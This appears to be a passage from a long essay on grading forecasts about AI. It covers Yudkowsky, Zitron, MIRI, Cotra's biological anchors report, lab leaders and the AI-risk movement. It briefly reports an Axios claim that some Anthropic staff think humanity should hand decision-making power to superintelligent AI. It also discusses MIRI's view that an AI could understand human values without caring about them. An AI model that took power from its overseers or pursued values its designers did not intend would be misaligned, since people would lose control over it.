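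Ngo doubted that exact probabilities matter much in practice, since a funder who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be will rarely change a grant because of it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah countered that someone choosing between work on AI risk and work on pandemics needs good probabilities as well as good ideas. Stopping a pandemic from wiping out humanity has lasting value only if AI doesn't wipe humanity out anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI halves the value of that work. A 95% chance, Ngo's guess at Yudkowsky's real view, leaves a twentieth of it, and a 99.99% chance, a figure Shah had heard second-hand, leaves one part in 10,000.

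Yudkowsky rates his own record more favourably. He has claimed that events since 2008 have supported his views over Hanson's, and that his early judgement that AGI would matter at all held up better than what most early effective altruists said. The pseudonymous writer Gwern also judges the debate in Yudkowsky's favour, because simple, general programs have replaced many specialised ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Hanson's dates looked bad, but that progress had been gradual and widely spread, closer to what Hanson expected.

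They can all find support in the same debate because neither debater said beforehand which observations would settle it. The basement scenario has held up poorly. By 2025 the AI boom was channelling trillions of dollars into data centres, according to Bateman and Zitron (2025) in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*. Nobody can yet score whether a sudden jump in ability still lies ahead.

### Luu on Zitron

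Luu began with a screenshot of a Reddit post mocking Zitron's failed predictions. He couldn't tell whether the selection was fair, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the articles it linked to. He dropped items he thought ChatGPT had misread, usually in a way that made Zitron look wrong. He also dropped claims that were unfalsifiable, almost bound to be true, or not yet settled by events.

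These are four of the claims he graded as wrong:

| Zitron's claim | What happened, according to Luu |
|---|---|
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini had 750 million users by the end of the year |
| Cursor, an AI coding company, had no realistic buyer, which implied no sale even at $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion |
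| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and profit from $69 billion to $83 billion |
| AI's factual errors were already about as rare as they would get, so its performance had reached a ceiling (2024) | Models went on improving |

The Gemini miss is the clearest because the forecast had a number and a deadline. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as reporting more than 650 million monthly users of the app in the third quarter of 2025, though he isn't sure what counts as a user. The remark about Meta is harder to score because it describes the present and has no date. Luu concedes that someone could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet.

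Luu also found that the Reddit post had treated Zitron unfairly. The post marked him wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but he had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise a lot more money, announcing a $122 billion round in March 2026, as The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* reports.

Zitron does not seem to have answered Luu directly. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, on Pixel Envy, reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned lots in those two years. But Luu documents wrong predictions as late as November 2025. Zitron kept to his view of the technology in an IT Brew interview, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, saying that models could do basically the same things as a year earlier, though they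 might be better at coding, and that companies had rigged the benchmarks that showed otherwise. His case has always been more about money than capabilities. In *Reality Check*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he complains that nobody has explained how OpenAI can recover from spending $9 billion to lose $5 billion in 2024.

His defenders make similar points. When the Hacker News user simianwords posted a list of Zitron's failed predictions from 2024, one reply was that nobody can time the bursting of a bubble, and that Zitron's data and analysis matter more than his predictions. Another was that AI's boosters have also been wrong, having said for years that AI was six months away from taking every white-collar job. A third was that when Zitron said a year's wait would not "fix" AI video, he meant it would not become a viable business.

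The point about timing is fair, but it also means Zitron can't claim credit for a crash that hasn't happened. As Luu says, the boosters' errors don't improve his record. The appeal to Zitron's data would be the best defence if the data were sound, but Luu quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found errors in the spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. When Lee corrected the dates, the discrepancy Zitron had found suspicious disappeared.

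### Choosing which forecasts to count

A fair grader chooses which forecasts to count before checking how they turned out. Luu came closer to this in his 2022 review of predictions by well-known futurists than in his review of Zitron. For the 2022 review, he took the names from a Wikipedia list compiled by others and read several whole books to find the predictions. He turned to Zitron only after seeing him mocked, and ChatGPT made the first selection of statements. ChatGPT may well favour statements that drew a lot of attention, and bold claims that fail tend to draw it.

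Garfinkel's selection was looser. He had read old essays and mailing lists some years earlier and got the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. For the post, he used the examples that came to mind, then realised he could not show that they were typical. He defends the one-sided list by arguing that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. That defence works for readers who already know the successes, but a newcomer who reads only the post will form too low an opinion of Yudkowsky.

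Luu's decision to leave out near-certainties matters because including them can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a pundit makes ten bold forecasts at 99% and all of them fail, for a Brier score of 0.98. If he adds 90 statements that were never in doubt, such as that a loss-making company will either find more money or close, his average falls to about 0.10. That is much better than the 0.25 he would get for answering 50% every time, although he is no better at forecasting. Luu was therefore right to leave out the prediction about OpenAI, even though it came true. But the rule requires judging what was obvious at the time, and someone who does this afterwards can discard an opponent's successes by calling them obvious.

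The grading scale can distort a record just as badly. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7% were. A smaller example is Daniel Miessler's *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, which commendably tries to cover everything one person said. Readers noticed that seven of the ten grades in the first version meant some form of being right. The revised version has five grades and gives no credit for predictions that are still open.

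### Confidence without numbers

Neither grader had many stated probabilities, so each inferred confidence from other signs. Luu used Zitron's tone, and would put some of Zitron's claims at 99.9999% or higher. A miss at 99.9999% has a logarithmic score of 13.8, compared with 2.3 for a miss at 90%, so even one would be damning. But Zitron exaggerates for effect, and a joke about firing an executive doesn't show that he was 99.9999% sure.

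The verdict doesn't depend on such an extreme reading. If Zitron was only 90% sure of each claim in the table, and the claims were independent, he would have had a one in 10,000 chance of missing all four. But they weren't independent, since most of them depend on AI disappointing people. If they had all been bound to be right or wrong together, the chance would have been one in ten. The true figure lies between the two, and it would be higher if Luu had left out many successes, though he reports finding hardly any.

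Garfinkel relied partly on Yudkowsky's tone and partly on the fact that Yudkowsky's fears led him to found an institute. But a person could sensibly found one over a 10% chance of extinction. Habryka also pointed out that Yudkowsky had called his date for superhuman AI only a guess. If he was 70% sure of it, his missed forecast, like Joan Pell's, is only weak evidence against the person who made it.

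A grader should treat forecasts without probabilities the same way whether they turned out right or wrong. At least one of Yudkowsky's critics refused to count his successes as a track record because they lacked probabilities, then welcomed Garfinkel's list of his misses, most of which also lacked them.

Both men have since become wary of putting dates on their predictions. One commenter on Garfinkel's post quotes Yudkowsky as writing, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Luu quotes Zitron as concluding that "it isn’t super useful to attach things to time", and found that Zitron made fewer dated predictions afterwards. Each may have good reasons, but this will make their later records harder to grade than their earlier ones.

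### Grading the reasoning as well

A forecaster can be right by luck or wrong for good reasons, so both graders also looked at the reasoning. Luu did this most fully for Zitron's claim that the big technology companies were dying. Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, which conflicted with most other estimates and with Meta's own figures. He had also said that Google was desperate enough to force AI into everything, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty that it could not find 500 million users for Gemini. Luu applied the same standard to the programmer Steve Yegge and rated him above his raw score, because his wrong predictions were mostly well reasoned and in the right direction.

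Reasoning is much harder to grade when informed people disagree about the argument than when the fault is a double-counted week. Garfinkel counts Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden takeoff and his coherence arguments as errors, but Habryka thinks Yudkowsky was right about both. To decide between them, a reader has to study the arguments about AI risk, and a track record was supposed to make that unnecessary. Garfinkel later said he might drop the coherence example. Only the two early forecasts on his list are clear misses.

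### What the two records support

Garfinkel's evidence is some reason to move Yudkowsky's most confident probabilities towards those of other well-informed people. Even Ngo, who disliked the post, saw a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. Ngo would correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's outlook a good deal of weight, whereas Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky no more weight than his peers. Two clear misses from more than 20 years ago are too little evidence to show whether Ngo or Garfinkel is right, and they don't justify dismissing one of Yudkowsky's arguments without reading it.

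The evidence against Zitron is stronger because his misses are recent, more numerous, and about subjects he still makes predictions on. His record is a reason to give little weight to his announcements that models have stopped improving or that a company's target is absurd, and to check his arithmetic. But it doesn't show that OpenAI will ever make a profit. Luu accepts that AI companies could still lose much of their value, though he thinks this would matter less than what the technology can already do.

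Neither man's record is a substitute for his camp's. Garfinkel wrote about Yudkowsky because people were deferring to him in particular, and he stressed that many other experts are very concerned about AI. Luu recommends another critic of AI, who writes as whitequark and whose reasoning he considers sound even where he disagrees with it. Luu did not grade whitequark's predictions, and Zitron's misses don't show how accurate they are.

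## The case for scoring organisations

Yudkowsky's early fear of nanotechnology led to the founding of MIRI, which hired researchers, raised money and published under its own name. Donors who relied on its work were trusting the institute as well as Yudkowsky. To judge whether that trust was sensible, they would need the institute's forecasting record, and it isn't obvious which forecasts belong in it.

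### Why an organisation might have its own record

An organisation usually takes more steps before publishing an opinion about AI than an individual, who can post one the same afternoon. Staff draft a position, colleagues review it, and someone senior approves it. The organisation may then spend money or change its rules based on that position. Outsiders can reasonably hold it responsible for a forecast produced this way.

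An organisation with good working habits could also have forecasting skill that outlasts its staff. When a researcher leaves, the data, methods and reviewers mostly stay, as do the managers who decide which questions deserve a report. Teams and training improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which gives some reason to think these things matter. Nobody has measured how large this lasting skill is in the organisations that forecast AI, and it may be small where staff change quickly.

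Incentives are another reason to score organisations. Suppose ten researchers at an institute each name a different year for the arrival of AGI, from 2027 to 2036. If AGI arrives in any of those years, the institute can advertise the correct forecast and dismiss the other nine as personal opinions. A critic can instead present the nine wrong forecasts as the institute's. Neither trick works if everyone knows beforehand which forecasts are the institute's.

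### When a group holds a view

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it "as a body", meaning that they will speak and act together as a single believer would. A member who then contradicts the view while speaking for the group has broken a commitment, and the others can complain. Gilbert rejects the simplest theory, that a group believes whatever most of its members believe, because a hiring committee can settle on a compromise candidate as the best choice although every member privately prefers someone else.

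Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that Gilbert's account makes it too easy for a group to believe something. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking kills, but jointly commit to treating it as safe. The account seems to imply that the company believes smoking is safe, and so isn't lying when it says so. Lackey holds that a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members believe it and their reasons fit together. Operative members are roughly those whose position gives them a say on the matter.

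A track record consists of what a source told people, so we can compile one without settling this dispute. If an AI company published a forecast of slow progress to calm regulators while its directors expected fast progress, the published forecast would still go on the company's record. On Lackey's account, the company would have been dishonest as well as wrong.

A statement counts as a group's own only if the speaker has the group's authority to speak on that subject and is using that authority at the time. A press officer can announce a company's safety policy, but her opinion of the next election is her own. Even someone whose job includes public outreach can speak outside that role. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris invited questions from the public but warned that his answers would represent his own views, not MIRI's, and that as a rule he wouldn't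 run them past anyone else there. Quoting those answers as MIRI's position ignores his warning.

A group also needs a way to form a view. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List contrasts organised groups with a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre. An expert panel or a court can vote, deliberate under rules or issue a joint report. The pedestrians have no such mechanism, so they have no collective judgement, even if they all agree.

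### The discursive dilemma

Having a procedure for deciding an organisation's view doesn't mean there is only one answer. An institute's three members might vote on whether powerful AI will exist by 2030 and whether, if it does, people will lose control of it. Anyone who votes yes on both should also expect a loss of control by 2030.

| | Powerful AI by 2030? | If so, does control fail? | Loss of control by 2030? |
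|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Tess | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority views are inconsistent with one another. If the institute votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it forecasts a loss of control, which only Ruth expects. If it votes on the conclusion directly, it forecasts no loss of control, but it can't explain why, since each premise of the argument for the opposite conclusion has majority support. Suppose that powerful AI arrives in 2029 and people keep control of it. The institute's forecast would be wrong under the first procedure and right under the second, even though its members' beliefs would be the same.

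Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that they have found no clear-cut solution, and that the problem casts doubt on the idea that several judges are wiser than one. The philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it to any group that must reach a conclusion from premises, and named it the discursive dilemma.

Better voting rules can't remove it entirely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always turn members' judgements into consistent group judgements while meeting a few modest conditions, a result they discuss in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004). Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of views from each member, count all members equally and treat every proposition the same way. The institute can get consistent judgements by breaking one of these conditions, for instance by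 letting the premises settle the conclusion or letting the director decide, but its forecast then partly reflects that choice.

Replacing votes with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. If each yes in the table means 90% and each no means 10%, Ruth's probability of losing control is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while Sam's and Tess's are both 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the institute takes the median answer to each premise, it gets 90% for both and forecasts an 81% chance of losing control. If it takes the median of the members' final answers, it forecasts 9%. If control isn't lost, the first forecast's Brier score would be 0.66 and the second's 0.01. Using averages instead of medians narrows the gap here, giving 40% from the premises and 33% from the final answers.

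A critic who wants to score an organisation has to look for the forecast it issued, because reconstructing one from its staff's opinions may produce a forecast the organisation never made. Movements are harder to score because they have no procedure for issuing a forecast. A critic who combines one member's views about dates with another's views about danger creates a forecast that nobody in the movement authorised.

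### What MIRI predicted about human values

A dispute in 2023 shows how hard it can be to establish an organisation's past view. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what people meant, even when their instructions were vague. Writers at MIRI had spent years writing stories about machines that follow instructions to disastrous extremes. Many people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about alignment.

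Matthew Barnett's charge was narrower. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separated three achievements that people tended to confuse:

- An AI understands human values, in the sense that it knows what people would approve of.
- People have an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. Barnett called obtaining this function the value identification, or value specification, problem.
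- An AI cares about human values, in the sense that it acts to promote them.

Barnett argued that MIRI people had expected the explicit function to be hard to obtain, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer. He concluded that they "should probably update in the direction of alignment being easier than they thought". He accepted that they had always seen getting an AI to care as a further difficulty, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared. Readers still misunderstood him, so he added a disclaimer at the top of the post: "I’m not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn’t understand human values."

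His evidence was a set of quotations. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a magical device grants the wish by hurling her out of it. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, calling it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

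Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He said he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans approve of. The difficulty was getting the right content into its preferences, and he insisted that MIRI had always meant preferences rather than predictions. Soares also thought Barnett had misread him. He pointed to the abstract of his own paper, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He only partly understood why GPT-4's answers to moral questions were supposed to matter.

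Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, went through the quotations one by one. After Barnett clarified his claim, Bensinger wrote that he didn't think "MIRI ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem". He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. He also conceded that people at MIRI had adopted the name "value specification" for whatever part of alignment would remain once an AI could reliably pursue some simple goal, such as making diamonds. They thought this part was smallish but not trivial.

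That last concession is compatible with a weak form of Barnett's thesis. If people at MIRI thought the problem was small but real, and GPT-4 made it easier, they had reason to become slightly more optimistic. How much more optimistic depends on whether a model's answers could safely guide a much more powerful system, and Soares and Bensinger thought they could not.

Barnett acknowledged in a footnote that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger were "three separate individuals" with their own nuanced views, but he thought they broadly agreed on this topic. The quotations still could not establish what MIRI believed, because they came from different years and different kinds of writing, and Bensinger had written the essay Barnett cited before he worked at MIRI. Another participant was confident he could summarise what all three would have thought in 2016, but Barnett replied that nobody could prove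 it.

The three men can't settle the matter from memory either. One later reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who has just read an old essay knows its contents better than someone who read it 16 years ago. That seems right about the text, but an accurate reading of Yudkowsky's essay shows only what he wrote. Showing that MIRI adopted it as an organisation takes further evidence.

MIRI's technical agenda is better evidence, because the institute published it to state its research programme. The 2017 version that Barnett quotes supports both sides. It describes writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form as "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, and adds that a system must pursue the intended goals as well as work them out. But it also says that although programming a rule to recognise cats is implausibly difficult, a system can learn to recognise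 them from examples, and could perhaps learn values in the same way. GPT-4 learned from examples, so it doesn't refute this passage, which also contains no date or probability. Compared with MIRI's own publication, Barnett's evidence shows a change in how hard one problem looks, which is well short of a failed forecast.

A year later Barnett regretted his careless language and restated his main point as a claim about a common belief "among people theorizing about AI safety around 2015", particularly on LessWrong. His evidence was much the same, but he now attributed the belief to a community rather than an organisation, and that claim would need its own evidence.

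### The biological anchors report

MIRI published too few official forecasts. A researcher at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds a great deal of AI safety work, did produce a detailed numerical forecast, but it is unclear how much of it can be attributed to the foundation. According to *Ajeya Cotra*, a wiki page that reproduces part of an older article, the foundation asked Cotra, then a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive.

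Her 2020 report dealt with "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives the report's main results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

The method compared how much computation it would take to train such a system with how much AI developers would be able to use. Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra took a weighted average of estimates based on several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computing capacity of a human brain. The second, which researchers call effective compute, depends on how much developers spend, how cheap chips become and how efficiently algorithms use each calculation. The forecast date is when the computation available reaches the amount required.

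In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought it had been right about most of the difficult things. Progress had come from ever larger amounts of computation, and Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices. But he considered her median about 20 years too late. Drawing on a review by John Crox, he attributed most of the error to algorithmic efficiency, which had improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% she assumed. As a result, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

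A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant growth,

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

which gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model was more complicated than this, but the calculation shows how a mistaken growth rate can move the date by a decade without any mistake about the destination. With updated growth rates, a later version of the model by her colleague Tom Davidson points to 2030.

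The mistake came partly from Cotra's own judgement and partly from the evidence she had. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 68% a year. She adjusted this rate downwards, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of a transformative system. At 68%, the rough calculation would give 18 years instead of 22, so her adjustment explains a little over a third of the ten-year gap. Most of the rest comes from the study, whose task turned out to be a poor guide. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

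*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, judges the report more harshly, arguing that Yudkowsky was right to reject the whole method because averaging guesses about something nobody understands doesn't produce knowledge. One of the anchors was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, most of it in tiny worms. Alexander defends the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. The reply counters that if a method can produce absurd extremes, there is little reason to trust its middle. This is a fair worry, but Alexander found that one bad input explains most of the error, which is evidence that the rest of the method worked tolerably well.

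Neither verdict is a score, because the 15% forecast runs until 2036, and even if transformative AI arrived next year, that wouldn't show 15% was unreasonable. People can already check the inputs, and the record on those is good except for one serious error.

### Whether the author or the funder owns it

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that accompanied the report, Cotra asked people not to share the report widely in brief form because its conclusions "don't reflect Open Phil's 'institutional view' yet". The next year, AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) still called it "her draft report". Cotra later wrote that the results had been close to her own considered probabilities at the time. On this evidence, the numbers should be attributed to her.

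But the foundation had commissioned the work, and Cotra posted it only after an internal review. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, also defended it on his blog, Cold Takes. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for limiting the range of plausible dates.

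By 2023 the foundation had moved closer to adopting Cotra's work. Open Philanthropy (2023) announced a prize for essays that might change its views on AI, and described the opinions of the staff members who would judge them. In a footnote, it included Cotra's material in the published work that "broadly represents the views of the panel". The panellists put the chance of AGI by 2043 at anywhere from about 10% to about 45%. If AGI arrives by then, a 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81 and a 45% forecast will have 0.30. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.20. The range doesn't give a single score for the panel, let alone for the foundation.

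A foundation that makes grants according to a worldview can't entirely disown that worldview when someone wants to score it. Schukraft, who ran the contest, discouraged readers from treating Open Philanthropy as having a single view, and denied in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) that the winning essays showed its "settled institutional tastes" in research. But the same announcement refers to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking".

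Some critics would put nearly all the blame on the funder. One commenter argued that the people who select and reward a forecaster deserve more blame than the forecaster. Another, replying to Alexander, wrote that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report and somehow get a conclusion that "doesn't shock the bureaucracy". If that happened here, correcting the bad input would not have helped, because other inputs would have shifted to keep the date respectable. One reply to this suspicion was that Cotra had little choice about the input that failed, since she had found hardly any other research on it. But the model had other inputs, and in 2022 she found several reasons to shorten her timelines that had little to do with the failed input. So the suspicion is hard to refute, although nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

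It is more accurate to divide responsibility for the result between Cotra and Open Philanthropy than to assign it all to one of them. Cotra is responsible for the probabilities and for the adjustment that made one of them worse. Open Philanthropy is responsible for commissioning the report, for the quality of its review and for whatever it did because of the conclusions. The claim that "Open Philanthropy predicted 2050" is wrong about the 2020 report, but a critic can fairly say that the foundation relied on a forecast that now looks too slow. The way to test that criticism is to look for grants that the forecast changed.

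### Laboratories and their leaders

The people who make forecasts at AI companies are often in charge of them, which makes it harder to separate personal statements from official ones. In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance, provisionally 65%, of arriving before 2028.

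The founders were forecasting different things, although their statements look like two versions of a company forecast. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which sounds more demanding than a minimal AGI. Legg gave a probability, whereas Hassabis gave only a range of dates. Each described his own expectations, and neither claimed to report a company decision. If Legg's event doesn't happen by the end of 2027, he will have a Brier score of 0.42 on the question, but Google DeepMind will have no score unless it adopts his number before then.

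Google DeepMind did publish findings about its own work. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *The News International* reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains.

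The two statements can both be true. AI may contribute a lot to each new model while overall progress stays at its old pace, for instance because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Something may also have changed between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu was talking about the laboratory he runs, on a subject where outsiders have to rely on people like him. His remark therefore belongs on Google DeepMind's record beside the October findings, and if later evidence shows that they conflict, the company will have to explain why rather than treat the interview as one employee's opinion.

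Employees without such authority are in a different position. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The company answered that it trains Claude, its AI model, not to undermine human oversight. According to *Newsweek*, Amodei, its chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its story.

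Axios described what some Anthropic employees believe about the future, while the company's answer described how it trains its product. Some employees may well hold the view, but that wouldn't make it Anthropic's forecast, because they had no power to forecast on its behalf. The report may help someone guess how the company will behave in ten years, but it isn't evidence of how accurate the company's forecasts have been.

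### When a statement is the organisation's own

The cases suggest that a forecast belongs to an organisation if at least one of the following was true before anyone knew the outcome:

1. The organisation issued it through the procedure it uses for official positions, such as a report under its own name that its leaders approved.
2. Someone with authority to speak for the organisation on that subject made it while acting in that role, and didn't mark it as personal.
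3. The organisation adopted it later, by endorsing it or by publicly giving it as a reason for a decision.

The time limit stops organisations from claiming their employees' successes and disowning their failures, and it stops critics from doing the opposite. Adoption counts only from the day it happens, and only for what the organisation adopted. Open Philanthropy's 2023 footnote therefore adds the broad outlook of Cotra's work to the panel's record, but it doesn't make her median date a foundation forecast from 2020.

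A disclaimer is good evidence that a statement is personal, but it has to cover what the person got right as well as what they got wrong. Shlegeris's notice means that MIRI can't take credit for anything he got right in those answers. A disclaimer no longer counts if the organisation goes on to use the forecast, because the third condition then applies.

People will probably argue most about the second condition. Amodei, who forecast that AI would soon write 90% of the code, heads a company that sells AI for writing code. Unless he presented the forecast as a private guess, it is reasonable to count it against Anthropic as well as against him. If he forecast an election, that forecast would be his alone. Forecasts by founders such as Hassabis and Legg are harder to attribute, because audiences listen to them partly for their inside knowledge. A company could remove the doubt by publishing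 its own forecast, with a probability and a date.

The same conditions determine whose forecast it is in the invented cases of the institute and the bank. Joan Pell's unemployment forecast is hers alone, because she posted it on her own blog and nobody at the Harrow Institute reviewed it. If Harrow had quoted her 70% in a fundraising letter before the question resolved, the miss would count against Harrow too. The bank analyst who blogs that a leading AI company will go bankrupt has made a personal forecast. If the bank publishes the same sentence in a research note to its clients and the forecast fails, the failure counts against the bank, just as it would against an institute that warns about AI.

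## The case for scoring movements

The argument for scoring a movement, even though it publishes no official forecast, is that its members tend to be right or wrong together. People who worry about AI read many of the same reports and build on one another's models, as Davidson built on Cotra's, so a bad number in a shared model will lead many of them to the same error. They also defer to a few well-known writers, which was Garfinkel's reason for examining Yudkowsky. They recruit from the same circles, depend on the same funders and campaign together. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, they helped to shape the Biden administration's AI policy and organised calls for international "red lines".

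Their opponents also see a single network. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blames hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". People who depend on the same funder have a reason not to differ much from its views, though shared funding doesn't prove that they share forecasts.

### How far one member's record reflects on another

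Suppose that a forecaster's skill, the T in the equation X = T + E, has two parts: T = C + D. C is what forecasters get from their movement, such as its models and sources, and D is what is peculiar to each of them. If the two parts are independent, then for two members of the same movement

correlation between their skills = Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(D))

where the variances are taken across people from many movements. If everyone copied the movement's views exactly, the correlation would be 1. If members had only a label in common, it would be 0. Suppose personal differences vary three times as much as movements do. The correlation is then 0.25, so a member whose skill is two standard deviations above average gives reason to expect a stranger from the same movement to be half a standard deviation above it. That is a modest but useful clue, though only statistical evidence can show how large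 C really is.

Closer links between a movement's members strengthen the case for scoring it as a unit, but they also leave fewer independent forecasts to judge it by. Forecasts that members copy from each other add little evidence.

A simpler, practical argument for scoring movements is that outsiders judge groups anyway, so they may as well use a group's past forecasts rather than its manners or reputation. A legislator's aide with one afternoon to prepare for a hearing on AI, for example, can't compile anyone's Brier scores, and will probably choose whom to call by the group they belong to.

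### Matthews's change of mind

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement he associated with mosquito nets and better conditions for hens. To his surprise, most of the conversations were about AI risk. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from people and animals it could help.

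Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now thinks mainstream institutions were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed.

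Matthews credits the people he met with being right about the views they shared. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and still do, but he says they were all open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important, would probably improve quite quickly and had a significant chance of transforming society. They also thought that helping society adapt was one of the best uses of a career. He concludes that he now trusts the movement, "this specific community of people", much more, though he admits that this is a blunt heuristic, given how much its members disagree.

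Some of his evidence is about careers. The people he met included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who became responsible for Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. But he says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and people are easier to remember after they become important. Two of the three weren't yet working full-time on AI safety. Their success does show that AI was worth a career, which he had doubted.

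Matthews discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and once employed Cotra. His employer's reputation gains if readers accept his argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers should look for evidence that doesn't depend on his judgement. He offers some by citing forecasts that Cotra and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, made at the end of 2024, which he calls "very, very accurate".

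### The forecasts for 2025

Cotra and Wildeford had both answered an AI Digest survey that asked for forecasts of where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that Cotra came 3rd and Wildeford 14th out of 421 entrants. By luck alone, the chance of both finishing in the top 14 would have been about one in a thousand. Matthews named them after the results were in, which makes this weaker evidence of skill, but both already had reputations as forecasters.

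The ranks of two prominent members can't show that the movement forecasts better than outsiders, because most of the people they beat held similar views. Half the entrants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The entrants' median answers are therefore better evidence about the movement than the two members' ranks.

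| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
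| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

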